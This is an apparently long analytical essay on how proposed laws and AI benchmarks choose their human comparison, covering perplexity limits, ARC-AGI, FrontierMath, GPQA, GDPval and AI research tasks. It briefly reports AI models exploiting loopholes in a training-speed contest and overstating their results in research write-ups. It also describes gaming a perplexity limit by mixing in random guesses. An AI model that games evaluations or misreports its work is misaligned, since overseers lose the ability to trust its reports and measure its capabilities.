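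Nobody could safely run the full test, so the draft relies heavily in practice on four "precursor skills": attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. Each counts only if the AI can exercise it without meaningful human direction. The government would have to prescribe precautions against any *material improvement* in these skills, which means an increase in the AI's capacity that an evaluation expert judges meaningful. This compares the AI with its own earlier performance rather than with a human, so a model could breach the limit by becoming noticeably better at hacking even if it were still worse than every professional hacker.

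Beyond monitoring, the proposal would make intentionally working on automated AI research an offence in itself. Developing superintelligence, intentionally or recklessly, could bring a life sentence for an individual and a fine for a company of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. If someone's work had materially improved a precursor skill, a court would presume a substantial risk of superintelligence, and the prosecution would then have to show that the person ignored or mishandled that risk. Most cases would probably be decided on how much an AI had improved, before anyone had to judge whether it could defeat an army.

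### Limits on computing power and text prediction

Rival governments must be able to check one another's compliance, which gives international proposals another reason to avoid comparisons with people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. It would halt development until people can build superintelligence safely, by limiting the scale of AI training, tracking chips and prohibiting dangerous research. Inspectors can count chips without having to decide whether an AI is a better lawyer than the best human lawyer.

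MIRI's commentary acknowledges serious drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead in AI, inspections might expose sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would suffer. A limit on computing power also restricts capability only indirectly, because a developer who found a more efficient training method could build a more capable model within the same limit. This is presumably one reason the draft restricts research as well.

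OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 to limit how far AI may exceed people returns to a human comparison, but with an unusual yardstick. Companies would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before they pass each limit, and *perplexity*, the text-prediction score that OpenAI favours, would show how close they were. To calculate it, the model reads a passage one word (or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible continuation. If the words that actually follow had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is

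(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

Lower perplexity means better prediction. If a model gives the next two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, so the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among four equally likely words.

It isn't obvious which humans this refers to. The simplest comparison would be with people predicting the same text, but in 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at this than even fairly small language models. By that standard, AI passed human level before ChatGPT existed, so the limit would have to be set somewhere above human level, with no natural place to put it.

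OpenAI could instead use perplexity as a stand-in for other abilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models with a perplexity of 6 tend to match typical specialists in most fields, and models with a perplexity of 4 tend to match the best. Either number could then represent human level, depending on which group OpenAI chose for the comparison. OpenAI would still have to make that choice, but perplexity would then make the threshold easier to check.

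Perplexity is also an average over text, so it has the weaknesses of a total score. A model could improve its score by predicting sports reports better, and it might acquire a dangerous skill with hardly any change in its score. The choice of text would determine how much each subject counts, so a test made up mostly of news articles would give virology very little weight.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with other companies on measurement, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. For example, a developer could mix a model's predictions half and half with random guesses. This would roughly halve the probability of each correct word, and so double the perplexity, without making the original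 model any less capable.

Kaplan also expects a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. This can make a model much better at programming or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company that had reached its limit could therefore keep improving the abilities that a comparison with specialists would measure.

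## How benchmarks choose their human opponent

A law that compares AI with people needs human scores, which would most likely come from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. Many benchmarks include a *human baseline*, the score that people achieved on the same tasks. When journalists report that AI has passed human level, they usually mean that a model scored above this baseline. The baseline depends on who took the test and how the designers combined the results. On several well-known benchmarks, the same AI score can be above human level by one method and below it by another.

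Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025). They concluded that the usual methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to support reliable comparisons, although developers often use them to claim superhuman performance.

### When "humans" score 100%

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks that need no specialist knowledge. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few coloured grids, works out the rule that changes one grid into another, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that two people scored 97% and 98% on the first version's private tasks. The designers treated this as confirmation that people could solve the tasks, although neither person had solved all of them.

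For ARC-AGI-2, the designers paid 407 members of the public to work alone on puzzles in 90-minute sessions. Between two and ten people attempted each puzzle in the final set, and at least two of them solved it, which is the basis for the claim that people can solve 100% of the benchmark. But the average success rate per puzzle was 75%. Some puzzles contain more than one test grid, and people solved 66% of the grids they attempted.

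A journalist could accurately describe an AI that solved 85% of the puzzles as either well ahead of the average attempt or well behind "humans".

The 100% also comes partly from the design, because Chollet and colleagues dropped candidate puzzles that fewer than two people could solve. A filter like this keeps some puzzles that most people fail. If ten people try a puzzle and each has a 20% chance of solving it, there is about a 62% chance that at least two will succeed, so the puzzle will probably stay in. On a benchmark made entirely of such puzzles, a typical person would score 20%, while the official human figure would be 100%.

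*H-ARC* (2024), an independent study, found a similar gap in the first version. About ten online participants attempted each puzzle, with three tries each, and 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one of them. The average participant solved about 76% of the easier public set and 64% of the harder one.

None of these figures is one person's score on the whole benchmark, which the single-person test would require. Participants in the ARC-AGI-2 trials, of whom there were 407, attempted an average of 33 of the 1,848 test grids each. The 100% figure is closer to a human frontier because it combines what different people solved, but it comes from a few members of the public rather than the world's best puzzle-solvers.

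The third version consists of small video games without instructions and measures how many actions a player needs. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten people tried each game, and the designers considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them completed it. The headline figure is again that humans can solve 100%. The paper gives no average score for one person, and its data are hardly enough to calculate one, because the 486 participants made about six attempts each and the finished benchmark has 135 games.

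To score an AI on a game, the designers need a more exact human baseline than "solvable". For each level, they rank the people who finished it by how few actions they took and choose the person in the middle, or just below the middle if the number of people is even. If that person took *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, the AI's score for the level is (*h*/*a*)², capped slightly above 100%.

Suppose four of the ten people finish a level, in 10, 12, 15 and 30 actions. The baseline is 15, the third-best result. An AI that also needs 15 actions does better than the six people who gave up and gets full marks, even though two people finished in fewer actions. If the baseline were the best person's 10 actions, the same AI would score 44%.

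*ARC-AGI-3* records a stricter baseline, the "best first-run playthrough", which combines the fewest actions anyone needed on each level, even if a different person did best each time. This is a small-scale version of comparing an AI with the best specialist in each field. The official score uses the median finisher instead, because one lucky run can't distort it. That is sensible for tracking progress, but an AI could score 100% even if one of the human testers had beaten it on every level.

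### Eight teams of mathematicians

FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems, some of which challenge even Fields Medal winners. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest it held at MIT in 2025 to find a human baseline. About 40 outstanding undergraduates and subject experts with graduate training competed in eight teams of four or five. Each team had four and a half hours for 23 problems and could search the internet and write code, but couldn't use generative AI or ask anyone outside the team. The contest compared the teams with OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, then the leading system on the benchmark, which solved 22% of the problems.

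| Human opponent | Human score | Result for the AI (22%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | Ahead |
| Highest-scoring teams | About 26% | Behind |
| All eight teams combined | 35% | Behind |

The last row counts a problem as solved if at least one team solved it. Of the 23 problems, the AI solved five, the average team between four and five, the highest-scoring teams six, and all the teams together eight. With so few problems, these margins are small, and Epoch AI reasonably treats the AI and the average team as roughly equal.

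Epoch AI also considers both of its own human figures somewhat unfair. The harder problems came from topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, and no team had experts in all four. The average team's score therefore probably understates what a team with that expertise would achieve. The combined score is too generous to people, because they get up to eight tries at each problem and the AI gets one. Epoch AI put the fair figure between the two, at 20–30%.

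The teams' combined score, counting every problem that at least one team solved, was 35%. It would have been about 81% if every problem had been equally hard and each team had an independent 19% chance of solving it, so the teams must have solved many of the same problems. Adding more teams like these would not have raised the combined score much, though adding a leading specialist in each subject might have.

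Epoch AI also reweighted the human scores to match the full benchmark, because research-level problems made up 70% of the contest but only 40% of the benchmark. This raised the average team's score to about 30% and the teams' combined score to 52%. The same reweighting would give the AI about 37%, but it actually scored 19% on the full benchmark. The AI therefore beats the average team if its reweighted score is used, but loses if its measured score is used. Epoch AI doubted that the reweighting was sound, partly because the easier contest problems may have been unusually easy, and settled on a broad human range of 30–50%.

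The FrontierMath contest tested reasoning in subjects that the participants knew. Epoch AI points out that the full benchmark covers too many fields for any one person to be familiar with the frontier of all of them. It therefore chose contest problems that needed less background or matched the participants' training, which removed much of the AI's advantage in breadth. Epoch AI thought AI would very likely already outscore any one person on the full benchmark. The best-specialist and single-person tests may thus have given opposite answers on FrontierMath in 2025, and the organisers had to decide which comparison to make before choosing problems. Models have since improved so much that the contest result is out of date.

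### One generalist against a simulated panel

In Microsoft's diagnosis study of October 2026, the AI correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports that the study had two human baselines. General physicians working without reference material got 22% right, and those with textbooks and internet searches got 36%. The AI was therefore nearly four times as accurate as doctors who couldn't look things up, and a little over twice as accurate as those who could. On more ordinary emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and doctors 47%.

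An earlier version of the study used only the stricter conditions, which ruled out search engines, textbooks, colleagues and specialists. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports that 21 British and American generalists scored 19.9% under those conditions in 2025. Giving doctors their usual books makes the comparison much fairer, and the AI still won easily.

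Books can't replace specialists, however. The journal's cases come from all over medicine, so one may need a rheumatologist and the next an expert in tropical infections. A generalist who works through a series of them is tested in many fields, and no doctor has studied all of those fields as the AI has. The study therefore tests breadth. It comes close to testing whether the AI is better than any one person overall, although the researchers used a sample of doctors and did not look for the best all-round diagnostician.

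Microsoft made much the same argument when it announced the first version in June 2025. It said that doctors have to trade breadth against depth and none can cover the journal's full range of cases, while AI can combine breadth and depth and exceed any individual doctor in many aspects of clinical reasoning. This supports the choice of opponent if the claim is about individuals, but it doesn't address the objection, which 박 also reports, that hospitals send such cases to specialists or teams.

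A panel of specialists would have tested depth of expertise, because each case would go to a doctor who treats that kind of disease and the AI would have to match someone with years of experience of similar patients. But the organisers would first have to choose the specialist, and that choice can reveal much of the answer. If a patient has a fever and a rash, sending the file to a rheumatologist rather than an infection specialist is a strong hint. A fairer design would compare the AI with a small group by giving the case to a generalist who can refer the patient or ask colleagues, as in a hospital, and scoring the final diagnosis.

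According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), the AI uses an "orchestrator" that runs a simulated panel of clinical experts, who decide together what to ask and which tests to order. Since the AI works rather like a group, its natural human counterpart would have been a panel too.

*Comparative accuracy of diagnosis by collective intelligence of multiple physicians* (Barnett et al., 2019), an older study, shows how much this could matter. It used cases from an online platform where doctors and trainees submit ranked lists of possible diagnoses. Harvard Gazette's *Pooling doctors' diagnoses could improve accuracy* reports that individuals were right 62.5% of the time. On cases within the specialists' own subspecialty, the study found that specialists were right 66.3% of the time, pairs of users 77.7%, and groups of nine 85.5%.

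An AI that scored 75% on those cases would have beaten the specialists but lost to every group, including pairs. The group members never spoke to each other, since the researchers merged their lists. Real consultations might do better, because doctors can question each other's reasoning, or worse, if everyone defers to the most senior person.

These percentages can't be compared with Microsoft's 83%, because the platform's cases were much easier for individual doctors than the journal's. They also understate what leading specialists can do, because the users were ordinary specialists. Still, specialists scored less than four points higher than the average individual, while pooling nine opinions added far more. If the same is true of hard cases, the most demanding human opponent for a diagnostic AI would be a team. 박 reports that Microsoft has begun a trial with real patients at a Boston hospital,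 which could test the AI under conditions closer to ordinary practice.

### Exams that specialists write

Many of the best-known AI benchmarks are exams, and their human scores usually come from a different person in each field. GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. People with similar training in another field scored only 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, even though they spent over half an hour on a typical question and had unrestricted web access, apart from AI assistants.

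GPQA directly measures how well specialists do outside their own subject. A biologist who took the whole exam would score about 65% in biology and 34% in each of physics and chemistry, which averages 44% if the three sciences count equally. An AI that scored 50% in every science would beat this biologist on average and in two of the three subjects. It would do the same against a typical physicist or chemist, but would lose in all three subjects if it faced a specialist in each. Leading models were around this level for part of 2024.

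The gap between specialists and outsiders is probably wider on GPQA than in ordinary scientific work, because the designers looked for questions that outsiders couldn't answer even with a search engine. The designers also hired ordinary specialists online, not the best in each field. The best organic chemist in the world would presumably score much higher than these specialists' 65%.

A typical specialist's score on GPQA is uncertain. It rises from 65% to 74% if we exclude mistakes that the experts later recognised as clear errors. On the 198-question "Diamond" subset, which developers use most often, the original experts scored about 81%, but that figure is too high because the designers chose the questions partly because these experts had answered them correctly. When OpenAI recruited its own experts with doctorates in 2024, they scored about 70% on the same subset. OpenAI's o1 model scored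 about 78%, and the company announced that it was the first model to surpass human experts on this benchmark. Against the original 81%, it would have fallen just short. OpenAI's baseline was fairer because the questions hadn't been selected using its experts' answers, but a regulator could have cited a published figure for either conclusion.

Humanity's Last Exam (Phan and colleagues, 2025) has 2,500 questions on more than 100 subjects from nearly 1,000 contributors. The designers kept a question only if leading AI models had failed it. No group of people sat the whole exam. The score of roughly 90% that articles often give for experts in their own fields is an estimate, not a test result. It may be too high, since a later review of the public questions found that experts disagreed with about 15% of the official answers.

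Nobody has measured how one person would do on the whole exam either, but we can make a rough estimate. A scholar who answered 90% of the questions in one of 100 subjects, and 5% in the other 99 through general knowledge and lucky guesses, would average just under 6% across subjects. A gifted mathematician could do better if every question counted equally, because mathematics makes up about two-fifths of the questions. Someone who solved half the mathematics and little else would score a bit over 20%.

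OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI agent that can search the web, scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam in February 2025. By then it had probably passed every individual person on total score, though it still failed most of the questions, which specialists had written. An AI scoring anywhere from about 20% to 90% could likewise be ahead of any one person overall but behind specialists in their own fields. The exam's name suggests a contest with humanity, and in a sense the exam does represent what people collectively know, because someone knew the answer to each question.

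### A typical professional

OpenAI's GDPval (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) tests office work from 44 occupations, such as legal briefs, engineering designs and care plans, rather than exam questions. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work and completed them, usually in about seven hours each. Other members of the same profession then compared the AI's version with the human one, without being told which was which. At the launch in September 2025, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in just under 48% of comparisons.

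GDPval changes the human opponent with the occupation, so an AI can't gain an advantage merely from breadth. But each opponent is a good ordinary practitioner. An AI that wins 60% of its comparisons with accountants is probably better than a typical accountant, but it may still be much worse than the best one. If the best accountant's work would beat a typical colleague's 80% of the time, the AI would still be behind, but GDPval has no such figure. Its designers could get one by asking the most respected people in each profession to do some of the same tasks and including their work in the same blind comparison.

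When a score combines wins with ties, two equally good opponents each score above 50%. If two equally good accountants tie in 10% of comparisons, each wins 45% outright and wins or ties 55%. An AI that scores 50% on this measure would therefore be slightly behind its opponent.

### What a test for a trigger would need

All of these baselines served their designers' purposes reasonably well. ARC-AGI's was meant to show that its puzzles were solvable, and GPQA's was meant to show that its questions were hard for people outside the field. A legal trigger has a different purpose, and an agency that adopted one of these numbers would also adopt a choice of human opponent made by benchmark designers rather than legislators.

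Google DeepMind's framework for measuring progress toward AGI comes closer to a general design. Burnell and colleagues would give people and AI the same tasks, instructions, answer format and tools. The tests would be private, and an independent organisation would check the tasks and results. Evaluators would calculate what percentage of the human sample the AI outperforms in each of ten mental faculties. They would also state how uncertain each score is, because a model can give very different answers when it repeats a task.

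Because each participant would have a score for each faculty, the same data could serve both the best-specialist and the single-person test. But the AI's percentile in each faculty would not be enough to apply either test. If an AI outperforms 99% of a sample of 1,000 adults in every faculty, ten people are still better than it in each one. If these are ten different people each time, the AI is the best at no faculty, but it beats every member of the sample in at least nine of the ten. If they are the same ten people each time, the AI loses to them in every faculty. The percentiles are identical in both cases, so evaluators would have to keep each person's scores together to distinguish them.

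The framework's sample, adults with at least an upper secondary education, would suit a law that compared AI with ordinary people, but not one that compared it with specialists. Testing a random sample of specialists wouldn't be enough either, because it could miss the best ones. If there were 100,000 cardiologists whose skill followed a bell curve, about 620 of them would be better than an AI that was 2.5 standard deviations above their average. If evaluators tested 100 cardiologists at random, the AI would still have a 54% chance of beating them all. Evaluators would need to test about 300 to have a 95% chance of including at least one from the top 1%, and roughly a quarter of the profession to have the same chance of including one of the ten best.

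Evaluators would have to seek out the best people through prizes, competition results, patient outcomes or the recommendations of colleagues. None of these is perfect, and some fields, such as management, have no agreed way to identify their best practitioners. Statisticians could instead estimate the best performance from a sample by assuming a shape for the distribution, but the estimate would depend heavily on that assumption because almost all the data come from nearer the middle.

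Luck creates an error in the other direction. Suppose 100 specialists are equally good, and each has a 70% chance of answering any question on a 50-question exam. The highest scorer will get about 85%, entirely by chance. An AI that could reliably score 80% would appear worse than the best specialist, even though it is better than all of them. Longer exams reduce this error, as does giving the top ten scorers a fresh exam and counting only their second result. The AI should have the same number of attempts as its opponents, unlike in the FrontierMath contest, where eight attempts were compared with one.

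The single-person test would require different recruits. To find the all-rounder, evaluators could give a large number of broadly educated people a short test in every domain, then invite the highest scorers to take the full tests. With 20 domains and a day for each, that is about a month of work per finalist. For the domain-count form, testing the AI first would be more efficient. If its ten weakest domains include music, law and chemistry, evaluators can look for people who are strong in those ten, because anyone who beats the AI in ten of the 20 domains stops it from winning most of them.

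In both tests, the AI fails if even one person outperforms it, and no number of wins can prove that no such person exists. The law would have to specify when the search for one may end. One option is an open challenge, in which the AI passes a domain if it beats a named panel and nobody else beats it within, for example, 60 days. A large prize would encourage strong people to come forward. Pay and effort matter in smaller trials too. *ARC-AGI-3* excluded some participants who had skipped quickly through the hard games to collect money for easy ones. A baseline set by bored people would trigger a halt too early.

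A human baseline can depend as much on which tools people may use as on which people are chosen. Reference books raised the doctors' score from 22% to 36%. It seems right to let people use whatever they normally use at work, except AI, because they could copy answers from the system being tested. Search engines now include AI answers, so evaluators might have to provide an archived copy of the web.

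Tools matter just as much for the AI. A *harness* is software around a model that manages its memory and lets it run code or divide up a job. On one ARC-AGI-3 game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness from researchers at Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness. The ARC Prize Foundation excludes such custom harnesses from its official leaderboard because it wants to measure how well a model handles new problems unaided. A regulator should probably allow them in its tests, because if a model needs a harness to outperform cardiologists or break into computers, its developer or a customer can add one after the test.

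Evaluators would also have to publish enough for others to check the test. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of AI's chemical and biological abilities, evaluators should report how many people took part, what qualifications those people had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Evaluators should also briefly explain their choice of human figure if it is neither an average nor the same measure as the AI's. For example, an evaluator who compared an AI's single attempt with the combined score of eight teams would have to justify that comparison in the report.

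Publishing a benchmark's questions would let developers train on them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) recommends keeping live questions private while disclosing where the questions come from, how hard they are, who wrote them, when they were last updated and whether they have leaked into training data. It calls transparency a weak tool, but one that outsiders need in order to challenge a result. If a benchmark result is used as a trigger, those outsiders would include a developer whose model had crossed the threshold, and who would have a strong incentive to argue that the evaluators had picked the wrong humans.

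## Where AI stands on each test in December 2026

Nobody has run a test like that on a current model. The available evidence comes from benchmarks, contests and open problems that use different human comparisons and often different AI systems. It suggests that AI has probably passed the easier forms of the single-person test. AI fails the best-specialist test if passing requires beating the best specialists in "essentially all" domains. If passing requires beating them in "most" domains, the result is unknown, because few studies have compared AI with the best people in a field.

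### The case that AI already beats any one person

A current model can draft a contract, suggest a diagnosis, prove a new theorem, translate between dozens of languages and write a working program, while no living person does all five at a professional level.

Scoring a higher average than any one person takes less skill than that list suggests. Suppose a polymath has trained in three of 20 fields and scores 90 in those three and 40 in the rest, for an average of 47.5. An AI that scored 48 in every field would have a higher average, although in every field it would be much closer to an untrained outsider than to a professional.

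AI models are well past the level of the typical specialist on self-contained office work. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of its comparisons with experienced professionals on the GDPval benchmark, a clear lead even allowing for ties. A person taking the same test would be compared with a nurse, a lawyer and an engineer in turn, and would lose to nearly all of them. An AI that matches the typical specialist in every field therefore beats every individual on total score.

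The best-known academic argument of this kind, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in *Nature*, makes the weaker claim that current language models already have general intelligence. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, where the four worked on the argument, describes its three levels of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation. The "expert" level requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The "superhuman" level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that leading models had reached the first two levels.

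Their reasoning relies on comparing AI with individuals. People often expect general intelligence to include every skill, they say, but no single person meets that standard, and "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". This puts AI in the same category as individual people, but the single-person test requires AI to beat each of them. The evidence for the expert level partly supports that stronger claim, since very few people could solve doctoral-level problems in several sciences, and fewer still could also win an olympiad medal. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 have since given AI a reasonable claim to part of the superhuman level too.

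Some criticism of the comment has no bearing on either test. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, argues that Chen and colleagues slip from discussing general intelligence to using the term AGI, and that the question itself is more of a problem than their answer. Other critics say that language models only recombine their training data without understanding it. Either criticism could be right even if AI outperformed everyone, because both tests compare only how well the work is done.

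### Three objections

**Long projects.** AI is much less reliable on long, messy jobs than on short, clear ones. When OpenAI staff delegate research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the company's agents finish 46% of them, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). At that rate, agents would complete only about 2% of projects made up of five such tasks in a row if nobody corrected their mistakes. Agents can retry and people can step in, but the example shows how a model that does excellent work on tasks lasting a few hours can still fail at a month-long project.

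The author and investor Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that benchmarks hide this weakness. He measures the longest task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports his estimates for real work inside the companies as about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's benchmark results for similar models are 41 and 33 times longer. Naam also discusses possible replies, including that some of the delegated tasks were impossible, in which case no worker would have reached 80%.

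This objection is weaker against the single-person test than it first appears. A lawyer can run a case for two years, which a current model probably can't do unaided, but the same lawyer couldn't run a drug trial or design a bridge. In the domain-count form, unreliability on long projects therefore makes the AI lose to a given person in the few domains where that person has trained, but it still wins most of the others. In the total-score form, this unreliability lowers the AI's score in every field, but a person's score on a long project in an unfamiliar field is also very low.

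**Learning on the job.** A new employee improves over months by remembering what went wrong last time and which colleague to ask. Public models mostly work from notes, files and whatever text they can hold at once. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, because someone who already knew the project would be faster.

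This weakness makes the AI lose one domain to nearly everyone, since almost every adult can learn a job. It also complicates the comparison in other domains. If speed doesn't count and a task may take two years, a bright outsider could spend the first year studying the subject and then do the task fairly well. Evaluators would need to set a time limit for people, or the test would measure how well the outsider learns instead of the outsider's present skill.

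**Tasks that ordinary adults do better.** The standard example used to be ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small video games without instructions. Leading models scored under 1% on it in March 2026. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The software around the models caused part of the earlier weakness. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when it could keep its private reasoning between actions and summarise older material instead of losing it.

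A model that scores 70% still fails some levels or uses more actions than the ordinary player who sets the baseline. Models may also still struggle with other everyday tasks, such as counting objects in a crowded picture, though the evidence for that example dates from early 2026 and models have improved a lot since.

Together, these weaknesses matter much more for some quotas than for others. Suppose there are 20 domains, and the AI loses three to almost any adult and another three to a particular person because of that person's training. It wins the other 14, so it passes the domain-count form for "most". At a 95% quota it may lose only one domain, so it fails if it loses one to almost any adult and one more because of the person's training.

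The choice of domains matters even more. An AI's breadth is decisive on a list of 20 professions, because a person has trained for only one or two. It helps much less on a list of basic mental abilities, where an ordinary adult is competent at everything and broad knowledge counts only once. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 on ten such abilities and gave it 57%, where a well-educated adult would score 100%. The model got zero for storing new long-term memories, and its far greater factual knowledge couldn't make up for that because the scale stops at the adult's level.

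That score is more than a year old and would be higher for a current model. Still, it explains how two informed people can disagree about whether AI has already overtaken every individual. If the domains are professions or academic subjects, AI very probably passes the total-score form, probably passes the domain-count form for "most", and probably fails it for "essentially all". If the domains are basic abilities, all three results are uncertain.

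### Mathematics and theoretical physics

The best-specialist test needs a separate verdict in each field, and AI's clearest win is in mathematics. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The company's announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), included a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result also settles, in every dimension, two other central problems of analysis. One is the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room it takes to turn a needle, which mathematicians had settled in three dimensions only the year before.

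A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, appeared in November. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. An AI that solves an open problem has outperformed everyone who seriously tried to solve it, which for the Riemann hypothesis includes many of the best mathematicians of the past century and a half as well as today's leading specialist.

QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the benchmark's hardest set of problems. The best score when Tier 4 launched in July 2025 was about 5%. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models. Nobody has reported a human score for the whole tier, though no mathematician knows all the fields it covers.

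These successes involve problems that someone had already stated precisely. Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and invent concepts that make old problems easier, and no one has compared AI with the best people at that. An evaluator who treated mathematics as one domain would probably rate AI above the best mathematicians, but one who scored problem solving and theory building separately would do so only for problem solving and would have no result for theory building.

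In theoretical physics, AI is compared with the experts who solved the test problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations, and the model got the right final answer on 49. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers first marked several of the model's answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the human solutions.

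Since speed doesn't count here, a world expert with enough days might also solve nearly all of the problems. The result is best treated as a draw with the strongest physicists on well-defined calculations, and a draw counts as a win. It provides little evidence of how well AI can choose a research direction or decide which approximation suits a new problem.

### Software and AI research

On November 20, METR published its latest comparison of AI with skilled people, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Public models also succeed about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, if a computer can check the answer. Faisal reports that most human times in the new set of tasks are estimates,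 because few people have completed such long tasks under test conditions.

METR's earlier measurements used professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience and little knowledge of the project. They are good practitioners, but an evaluator looking for the world's best programmers would choose other people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that shifting the human times by the typical spread between people would change AI's measured task length by a factor of 2.3. If the humans had been faster by that amount, a 27-hour result would have been roughly 12 hours for the same AI. This adjustment still wouldn't show how the AI compares with the very best programmer.

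Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) also tests programming, and grades an AI's changes by whether the person in charge of a software project would accept them. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November. Without a human score on the same tasks, this doesn't show whether the model is better than professional programmers, who also have changes rejected and revise them after criticism.

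A small contest comes closer to testing AI against the best human opponent. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes an attempt to beat the fastest known method for training an image classifier to 94% accuracy on one chip. Claude Fable 5 reached the state of the art, but it also tended to exploit loopholes in the task. The post notes that people had put some effort into the existing record but had not pursued it very aggressively, so beating it isn't the same as beating the best engineers at their best.

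AI research also requires inventing new methods, and AI's results there are much weaker. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method and still didn't fully solve the task.

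That test compared the models with the researchers who had found a successful method, and most AI researchers never find one as good. Losing to them is enough to fail the best-specialist test, but it doesn't show that the models are worse than a typical researcher. Other experiments found a similar lack of originality. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran models without internet access on a competition to train a language model faster, and reported that no run produced a fundamentally new method. The winning ingredients all resembled ones in published work.

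In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents pursue two research questions that researchers had answered in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both of the resulting papers. MINT Research notes that the Princeton-based project had its participants record predictions before the runs, which makes it harder to reinterpret a result afterwards. Two papers are a very small sample, and a human outsider given the same questions might also have failed.

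METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgement, such as designing new evaluations for its staff to use. The staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. The gap is closing, though, as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

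OpenAI's figures also vary widely with the type of work, a pattern that the subtitle of its *Research acceleration* (2026) calls "The jagged frontier". Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeed on 79% of jobs that involve checking training runs, but fail on 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. The 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours was up from 23% in March. The only human comparison behind these percentages is an estimate of how long each task would take a person, and OpenAI's researchers presumably fail at some of their own tasks too.

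A model can also greatly speed up research without outperforming researchers. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from early November, which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. That pace reflects the work of people and AI together, and a laboratory could double its pace with assistants who were worse than its best scientists at everything except routine work.

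### Paid freelance work

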